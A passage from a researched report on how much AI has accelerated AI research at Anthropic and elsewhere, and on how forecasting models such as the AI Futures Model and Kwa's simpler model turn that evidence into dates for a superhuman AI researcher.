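| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | About 1.8 |

The 80% is a subjective estimate. If the share were 50%, AI alone would account for only a 1.45-fold pace when the overall pace is 1.9-fold. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, but hiring, better data and ideas that people had without AI could still have contributed. METR thinks such factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later.

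Anthropic's staff disagreed about what caused the speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Progress has also sped up before without automated research. Epoch AI linked the acceleration in public benchmark scores to reasoning models.

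METR also describes AI mainly as a help to human researchers. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers mentioned "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

### Why staff must be much more than 1.7 times as productive

Research also needs computing power, so overall progress speeds up by less than the staff do. Cotra estimates the gap in three steps.

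If AI improves only the algorithms, the other part of effective compute, training computation, keeps growing at its old rate. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace would then require algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That range follows if algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. With a half share, computation contributes 0.5 and algorithms contribute 0.5 × 3, for a total of 2 times the old pace.

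Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs, and gives the two equal importance. If the computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour productivity. Staff have to become four times as productive to double it. Putting the two steps together gives:

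overall pace = c + (1 − c) × √L

Here L is how many times more productive the staff are, and c is the share of earlier progress that came from growth in training computation.

| Staff productivity (L) | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace, if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress | Overall pace, if they supplied two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.2 times |
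| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2.0 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

In this model, making staff 1.7 times as productive raises the overall pace by only 15–20%. Staff would have to be four to six times as productive to make the overall pace 1.7 times as fast.

The required gain rises again at the last step, because researchers who work faster also use up the easier ideas faster, and each new improvement then takes more work than the one before. Companies used to offset this by hiring and by buying more computing power. If they don't buy computing power faster, the gain from AI has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace. Cotra therefore thinks doubling the pace of progress might now take a tenfold gain, though substantially more or less is plausible.

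Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinks no amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research as much. Anyone who finds that gain implausible has reason to doubt either METR's estimate or the model. The model assumes equal weights for labour and computing power, and with more weight on labour, a smaller gain would be enough. It also leaves out delays that AI can't remove by working faster, such as training each new generation of models, which the research group Forethought says could take months.

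### Code and automation at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. Code per engineer stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic reported a figure of over 45 times for the third quarter in the filing.

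A more direct measure is how much of the research AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Overly generous ratings would inflate the estimated share, but the rise would still be real if the ratings were equally generous in both months.

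Tom's Hardware reported two more results. Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. These speedups are strong evidence of better engineering, but the test has a clear goal and a numerical measure of success, which a researcher deciding what model to train next doesn't have.

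Lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. AI makes code easier to write, so people write code that previously wouldn't have seemed worth the effort, such as a tool they use once. It can also write a longer program than a person would have.

In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to convert the figure into a gain for researchers. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and each line is as good and as concise as before, a Cobb-Douglas model gives:

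8^0.5 = 2.83

The other standard models Kwa tried also gave more than 2. He argues that the rest of the job can't be a strict bottleneck, because if it were, people who used their time well would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code. One reader replied that this seems to assume nobody wastes code. Another described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Kwa presents the assumptions as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

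For the third quarter, when researchers produced 45 times as much code, the same formula gives a 6.7-fold productivity gain. If both figures count code the same way, researchers would have become more than twice as productive within about three months. It is more likely that much of the additional code was less useful, or that Anthropic counted it differently.

### What staff report about themselves

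Staff estimates have risen even faster than METR's estimate of progress. The LessWrong user wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic document in which heavy AI users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. For Mythos Preview, the figure was 4x. By October, the average was about 12x, but METR treated this as very loose evidence because it came from informal polls in which employees voted with Slack emoji.

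The claim that AI made Anthropic's employees four times more productive is stronger than it may sound. On one natural reading, described in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its AI tools and having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without tiring, including in meetings and while thinking. According to the article, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was giving that much help.

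People can overestimate the gain without being dishonest. Suppose a researcher spends an hour using AI to make charts that would have taken two days by hand. The researcher might report a sixteenfold gain, but without AI they would have skipped most of the charts. In a May survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about working faster and producing more value. METR regards surveys as flawed but useful, and thinks their most serious problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

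Poor surveys can also make AI look less capable. In February, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models posed very little risk from automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

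Cotra observes that the reported 12-fold gain is close to the tenfold gain the model requires. This is weak support, because the poll answers may be inflated and the model could easily have produced a figure of five or 20 instead of ten.

### METR's trial and what changed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (habryka, 2025), a repost of METR's account, describes a controlled trial that avoids relying on people's impressions. METR randomly varied whether experienced developers could use AI while working on their own open-source projects. They took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. METR presented this as a snapshot of one setting, and the tools have improved greatly since then. But the trial is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, since people tended to overestimate how much AI had helped them.

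METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, but by February 2026 the method was becoming unreliable. METR (2026) reported that many more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers gain the most from AI, leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on any one task was hard to measure.

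METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered the new data only very weak evidence of how much more. The follow-up weakens the case for quoting the 19% slowdown as a current result, but doesn't provide a reliable estimate to replace it. Neither study measured research at an AI company, where people spend much of their time choosing and interpreting experiments.

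### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

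Google may have been behind in using AI for research. In *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (Axios, 2026), a DeepMind employee said the company had not prioritised agentic coding, in which AI carries out longer programming jobs by itself, while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT. If so, Google could see the same acceleration later. Alternatively, Anthropic's 1.9 may partly reflect a slow starting period, and DeepMind's steady line may be closer to what automation has achieved so far. The available figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because the companies use different indices and no outside group has published a comparable assessment of DeepMind.

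The company's message changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu may have been referring to progress made after the October report, or to a contribution too small to change the trend in the company's index. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and a company competing for customers and staff has reasons to describe its progress as rapid.

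DeepMind's result is a reason to use a figure closer to 1.4 than 1.9 when forecasting the whole industry's progress. But only one company has to build a Superhuman AI Researcher, so for that milestone the pace at the fastest company matters more than the average.

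## How do models turn a trend into a date for a superhuman AI researcher?

To predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, a forecaster who knows that one company's research has sped up must also estimate how far today's AI is from that level and how much the pace will change along the way. The AI Futures Project built its AI Futures Model to estimate both, and has updated its forecasts three times since releasing the model in December 2025. In November 2026, the group's methods gave dates for SAR between February 2027 and mid-2028.

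### Inside the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) is a post that introduced a model of the leading AI company. The company's chips, staff and software determine how fast its AI improves, and the improved AI then does more of the research. Thomas Kwa of METR summarised the model's equations in a comment on the post. The versions below are simplified.

Ability enters the model as effective compute:

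effective compute = training computation × software efficiency

As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped logistic curve. By default the curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so at some point AI can do every coding task, and the model places the Automated Coder (AC) at that point.

Until then, people do the remaining tasks, and these hold the company back because extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. Extra coders also bring diminishing returns, since 100 programmers working side by side don't finish a project 100 times as fast as one. The model allows for this by taking roughly the square root of the total:

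useful coding labour ≈ √(total coding labour)

Useful labour and chips determine how many experiments the company can run. What it learns from them depends on research taste. In the December version, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. AI's taste improves with effective compute. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and faster later.

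research effort = research taste × experiments run

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

To illustrate the feedback loop with invented numbers, suppose AI quadruples a company's total coding labour, which doubles its useful labour. If labour and chips matter equally and the stock of chips stays the same, the company can run 1.4 times as many experiments. If AI also improves average research taste by 20%, research effort rises 1.7-fold, and software efficiency grows 1.7 times as fast. Once software efficiency has doubled, a β of 0.3 reduces its growth rate to 1.4 times the original, unless better AI has raised research effort again by then.

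After AC, the pace depends mainly on taste and on how efficiently AI codes. SAR arrives when AI's taste matches that of a staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the best one. Whether taste alone can then keep progress accelerating depends on β and on m, the number of doublings of taste that come with each doubling of effective compute:

length of the next doubling of research speed ÷ length of the last one = 2^(β ÷ m − 1)

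Eli Lifland's median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before. If m were 0.4 instead, each doubling would take 14% less time than the one before. Successive doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations run across Lifland's range of uncertainty.

### What the model measures and what its authors judge

The model has 33 parameters, according to Kwa's METR note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). To make a forecast, the group gives each uncertain parameter a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the simulation, records when each milestone arrives, and repeats the process many times. The model's median date for SAR is the date by which half of the runs have reached it.

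| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of time horizons | 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland), April 2026 | METR's measurements, adjusted by judgement |
| Time horizon needed for AC | 1 year (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Judgement |
| Present coding uplift | 2x (Kokotajlo, August 2026) | Judgement, drawing on surveys and a METR study |
| Growth in chips and staff | Changes from year to year | Past data and projections |
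| Taste of top researchers, compared with the median | 3.7, later 4 (Lifland) | Judgement |
| How fast AI's taste improves (slope) | 2.3 (Lifland), 2.69 (Halstead) or 3 (Kokotajlo), August 2026 | Judgement, informed by how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures |
| Speed of research with unlimited coding labour | 2 to 201 times the normal speed (90% range) | Judgement |

Few of these values are direct measurements. The rest are judgements, which can lead to very different personal forecasts. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of AC by April 2030, and Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

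### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute AC needs, which nobody can measure directly. The group calls a trend used to make this estimate an anchor. Until August 2026, the only anchor was METR's time horizon. The model converts the trend in horizons over time into a trend over effective compute, then extends it to the horizon that AC is assumed to require.

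The required horizon is a guess. Kwa commented in December that even a three-year horizon, let alone a 125-year one, was far more than AI would need to automate most coding. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too long and had set his own figure much lower. Going from three years to 125 takes 5.4 doublings, or nearly two and a half years if horizons double every five and a half months.

The shape of the trend affects the date even more. The model allows horizons to grow superexponentially, and Kwa found that changing the parameter that controls this could move AC from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo's settings gave AC in 2029. Changing only the trend, from superexponential to exponential, moved it to 2034. An exponential trend with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gave 2030.

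Kokotajlo's argument for the superexponential is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Its horizon will then be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. One reader of the December post objected that this argument concerns only the relationship between horizons and effective compute. The reader said it gives no reason to think that AC needs less effective compute, so it shouldn't bring the date forward as much as it does. Lifland replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI was an AC.

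That reply holds only if horizons on test tasks carry over to a company's real coding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on random internal tasks at AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at four months per doubling. A forecaster who uses this anchor has to decide which kind of task AC's requirement refers to.

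In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added an anchor based on revenue, which treats the leading AI developer's annualised revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, or roughly every year. The project expects slower growth, with a median of five to seven times a year, and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reaches AC. If that guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, neither of which is much evidence of whether AI can replace its engineers.

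The group gives the most weight to its third anchor, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The uplift that corresponds to AC is easier to estimate than the required time horizon or revenue, and the forecast depends less on the shape of the curve. But uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon.

### Working the uplift method

An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so the method extrapolates the part above 1. It assumes that this part grows exponentially:

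waiting time = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

In the update of 16 August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The part of the uplift above 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

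| Estimate changed | Doublings needed | Wait | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32x at AC | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

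All of these alternatives have some support. The full model puts AC at an uplift of 32x in the median case, but the authors think the true figure is a little lower because AI can be less efficient than people at coding tasks and still be useful. The 1.04x and 1.2x figures are the ends of the range from METR's follow-up study, which METR considered biased downwards. The 4x figure is the average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo also considered Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate that AI made all AI research labour, not only coding, 1.7 times as productive.

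The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the true trend was slower.

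These surveys are poor data for a trend line. The 1.25x was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean from a different survey. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the size of the reported gains because METR found that engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo answers that this bias would have to be growing to distort the doubling time much. If staff always report twice as much extra help as they get, the reported gains of 0.25 and 3 are both double the true gains, and their ratio is still 12.

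This defence applies to the slope of the trend but not to its starting point. If Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x should be 1.2x, AC arrives a year later even with the same doubling time. The errors could also partly cancel, since someone who discounts the surveys heavily might choose a longer doubling time and a lower bar for AC.

In the full model, the doubling time changes. As AI approaches AC, the last tasks that need people disappear, and uplift grows faster than exponentially. The model also includes the feedback from faster research and any changes in the supply of chips and staff.

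With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the parameters for all three anchors and they all feed into the same model of effective compute. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing values, but they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting those parameters.

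### From AI 2027 to August 2026

The group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecast a superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as an AI that completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and is efficient enough that 5% of the company's computing power could run 30 agents at that speed for each of its human researchers.

The blogger titotal criticised the model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One objection concerned a superexponential curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into five years, so the horizon reaches infinity by then whether it starts at one second or one day. titotal argued that the curve had too little justification and fitted METR's past data poorly. titotal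 also questioned how the model estimated AI's contribution to research in the years before the superhuman coder.

The December 2025 model kept the superexponential option, for the reason Kokotajlo gives about tasks of any length. Its developers conceded more about AI's early contribution, finding that the old model had ignored diminishing returns. If AI permanently doubled research speed, the old model permanently doubled the growth of software efficiency, even though ideas get harder to find. Its method of filling in values between the present and the superhuman coder also overstated AI's effect, and about half of that excess came from a bug.

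With Lifland's median parameters, the main version of the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The authors attribute about two years of the difference to the smaller contribution from AI before the milestone, about a year to slower projected growth in chips and staff, about a year to counting the chips that experiments need, and another year to other parameter changes.

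Kokotajlo's personal forecast for AC was 2030, while his version of the model gave a date a year earlier. He mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates and planned to return to it within months.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 | The December 2025 model |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a shorter required horizon for Kokotajlo |
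| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Uplift and revenue anchors |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's version 1.1 and added newly tested models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland shortened his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon needed for AC, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

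A plain exponential gives a rough estimate of how much each change moved the date. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which suggests an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. Reaching three working years (6,000 hours) takes 11.3 doublings, or 62 months at the old rate and 45 at the new one. Cutting the requirement to one working year reduces the wait to 39 months at the new rate. Most of the revision, 17 months, therefore came from the faster doubling time, which METR's data could inform. The other six months came from lowering the requirement, which was a judgement about one impressive model.

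In August, Lifland kept a personal median later than the model's because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and a shortage of training data could slow progress. Similar caution had helped with the *AI 2027* model, one version of which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, which Lifland now considers closer to the truth. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

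### The November methods

METR's report then changed the starting point. Its public part showed Anthropic's internal index rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes tune"). Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

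| Method | What it assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each ECI point adds a growing amount of uplift | July or December 2027 |
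| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters. For uplift per index point, the December date comes from taking the staff's reports at face value. The July date comes from assuming that AI gave no meaningful help until 12 months ago, which makes the trend steeper because the whole speed-up happened within a year.

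Four of the six methods leave out some or all of the further acceleration that better AI would cause, which could make their dates too late. But the labour method's date could be too early, since staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The methods give similar dates partly because several of them depend on figures from Anthropic. If the company's recent progress was unusually fast for reasons that won't last, most of the dates in the table are too early.

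### How filtering works

The filtered forecast uses the existing model and its parameter ranges, but keeps only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by the amount METR's report implied. It is based on when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives in those runs. This filtering helps estimate parameters that nobody can measure. Runs in which AI speeds up research early tend to have parameters that also bring later milestones sooner.

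In the December post, for example, research speed after full automation doubled at least as explosively as in the old *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35%. The parameter ranges were the same, but selecting runs by one result changed the mix of parameters.

In the typical run that passed November's filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Some outside support comes from preliminary P-Zero Research results that Halstead mentioned, in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

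A stricter filter, which required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 as well as 1.7x in November, gave a later date for SAR. Under this filter, the part of the speed-up above 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months, which is slower than in most runs that passed the first filter. The February 2027 date therefore depends on a steeper rise in the months before November than the group's own estimate for May suggests.

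Half of the filtered runs reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, less than three months after the start of December 2026. That would be an extraordinarily fast move from AI that mainly helps researchers to AI that can replace a team of the world's best. Lifland and colleagues don't adopt February 2027 as their own forecast.

### When the model is surprised

The filtered forecast comes from runs that the authors considered unlikely three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of the August simulations showed a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

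Filtering finds the best explanation within the model, but it can't test whether the model itself is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before November a forecaster gave the model an 80% chance of being right and a different account of AI research a 20% chance. Suppose also that a 1.7-fold speed-up had a 4% chance under the model and a 20% chance under the other account. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should lower the model's chance of being right to about 44% (0.032 out of 0.072). The filtered date should then get less than half of the weight, and the date implied by the rest depends on what replaces the model.

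Lifland and colleagues looked for a better explanation, including different parameters and changes to the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusions. A possible explanation is that the new model gave AI a smaller effect on research before full automation, which was the largest single reason for the later dates in December 2025. With Lifland's median values, AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1 at the time. If METR is right, the new model reduced this effect too much, although the reason for including diminishing returns is still sound.

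METR's estimate could also be wrong, or too much of it could be attributed to AI. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the trend growth of computing power for experiments multiplies the overall pace by 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

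Tadepalli also doubts the productivity gains needed for the 1.7 figure. The same model implies that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into a labour gain of about 1.3x and an overall speed-up of only 1.10–1.12x.

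The OpenAI figures are a useful check because a question about trade-offs is harder to answer carelessly than one about multiples. But they come from a different company. They also measure the gain over GPT-5.2, which was itself useful for research, so they understate the gain over having no AI. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher than the survey implies. If the true figure is near 1.2x, the filter selected the wrong runs, and forecasts made before November need much less revision.

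### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa built a model with eight parameters in about 15 hours, partly to test whether the AI Futures Model's conclusions depend on its complexity. It doesn't use time horizons or treat research taste as a separate skill. Two equations do most of the work:

growth rate of software efficiency = (staff ÷ (1 − f))^α × chips^ζ ÷ (software efficiency)^β

f = logistic function of log(effective compute)

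Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do only the rest, so automating half of the tasks doubles the effective labour on each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra chips help.

Most of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious. In the model, AI never automates all of the work, work on one task can't replace work on another, and abilities don't grow superexponentially unless chips and staff do. The exception is that the model sets no limit on what a company could achieve with unlimited chips.

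Kwa estimated that in January 2026 AI could do 25–50% of research tasks and software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. In the model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Together, these two rates make effective compute grow about 13-fold a year until 2029. If effective compute has to rise 12-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%, which is within Kwa's range, going from 50% to 99% takes a rise of about 100,000-fold. At a constant 13-fold a year, starting from 50% in January 2026, that would take four and a half years, until mid-2030.

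The full simulations give a later median, partly because automation usually starts below 50% and growth in computing power slows. The note's summary puts 99% automation in late 2032, while a later passage gives mid-2032. Kwa doesn't place much weight on the exact date. The results are most sensitive to β and to how quickly automation rises with effective compute, and both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

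The milestones differ slightly, because automating 99% of tasks still leaves people doing the last 1%. But a model with a quarter of the parameters and no superexponential growth gave a date in the early 2030s, within a few years of the group's forecasts at the time. It is therefore possible to argue for SAR in the early 2030s without the most speculative parts of the AI Futures Model, though the argument for 2027 depends on a faster recent pace.

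METR's November findings are hard to fit into Kwa's model too. The table uses an α of 0.225, from the middle of Kwa's ranges.

| Tasks automated | Effective labour | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.8 times |

AI would have to do about 90% of research tasks to make software progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with the highest α in Kwa's range, 0.35, it would have to do 78%. The required share is higher if the 1.7 applies to all progress, including progress from more training computation. Unless automation has risen very quickly since January, either labour matters more than Kwa assumed or AI's share of the speed-up is smaller than METR guessed.

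### Davidson's toy model and the step after SAR

Tom Davidson of Forethought starts from the intelligence explosion rather than from coding. According to Lifland and colleagues, his toy model predicts superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to come first, so it would arrive in 2027.

The date is no more reliable than the assumption that software progress will accelerate. In models of this kind, an explosion happens if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency, because the next doubling then takes less time. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows unless the company adds chips, and the toy model gives no reason to expect superintelligence in a year. An earlier paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope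 calculation and says its specific numbers deserve little confidence.

Tadepalli's main objection to a 2027 forecast for superintelligence also applies here. In the AI Futures Model, the step from SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) consists of more AI research, so evidence of faster research brings both dates forward. Many people with later forecasts think this step depends on things outside the company, such as collecting data from other fields, so they could accept every November date for SAR and still expect TED-AI much later. METR studied only AI research at Anthropic, so its report can't settle this disagreement.

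## Why might a steady trend fail to reach the milestone?

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue and that a model far enough along it can do what the milestone requires. The second assumption could be wrong even if the first holds. A model could reach a time horizon of a working month, or a score of 200 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and still be unable to replace a research team.

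### Scales without equal units

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that nobody can really say whether AI progress is steady or accelerating, because no measure of AI capability has equal units. A degree is the same size anywhere on a thermometer, but going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark might take a much bigger or smaller improvement than going from 80% to 90%. A higher score is still good evidence of a better model, but the gap between two scores doesn't show how much better it is.

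In an invented series of models, the 50% time horizon doubles every year, and each doubling also doubles the odds that a model completes a one-hour task.

| Year | 50% time horizon | Doublings since the start | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4 | 94% |

The models and their ranking are the same in every column, but the rate of progress depends on the measure. Progress speeds up when measured in hours, from one extra hour in the first year to eight in the fourth. It is steady when measured in doublings, and it slows down when measured by success on one-hour tasks, from a gain of 17 percentage points in the first year to five in the fourth.

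Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had horizons of 293 and 719 minutes on the figures Lewis used. Hardly anyone believes that this one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it would be if ability rose in proportion to minutes. Measured in doublings, the update was 1.3, about a tenth of the distance from GPT-2, which could manage tasks of about two seconds, to Opus 4.5. That sounds more reasonable, but it doesn't prove that every doubling is an equal gain in ability. Lewis suspects that the trend is exponential partly because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them.

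The ECI's units also depend on an assumption, because the shape of Epoch AI's logistic curve determines how many points apart two models are. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models somewhat differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem and worries more about how researchers choose benchmarks, since they tend to design new ones around what the current models can almost do.

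This could explain some of the acceleration that Epoch AI found around 2024, both in the ECI and in METR's time horizons. Researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at about the time reasoning models appeared. Lewis estimates that the new benchmarks separate slightly better models from slightly worse ones about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks did. METR's old suite combined very short tasks with longer ones, and scores started rising faster around the time models had mastered the short ones.

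Long tasks can magnify small improvements because they consist of many steps. If a task takes 100 steps, raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.5% raises the success rate on the whole task from 37% to 61%. Models improving at a constant rate could therefore appear to accelerate as they moved on to longer tasks. WeirdML, a single benchmark rather than several joined together, showed no acceleration. This fits the explanation, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

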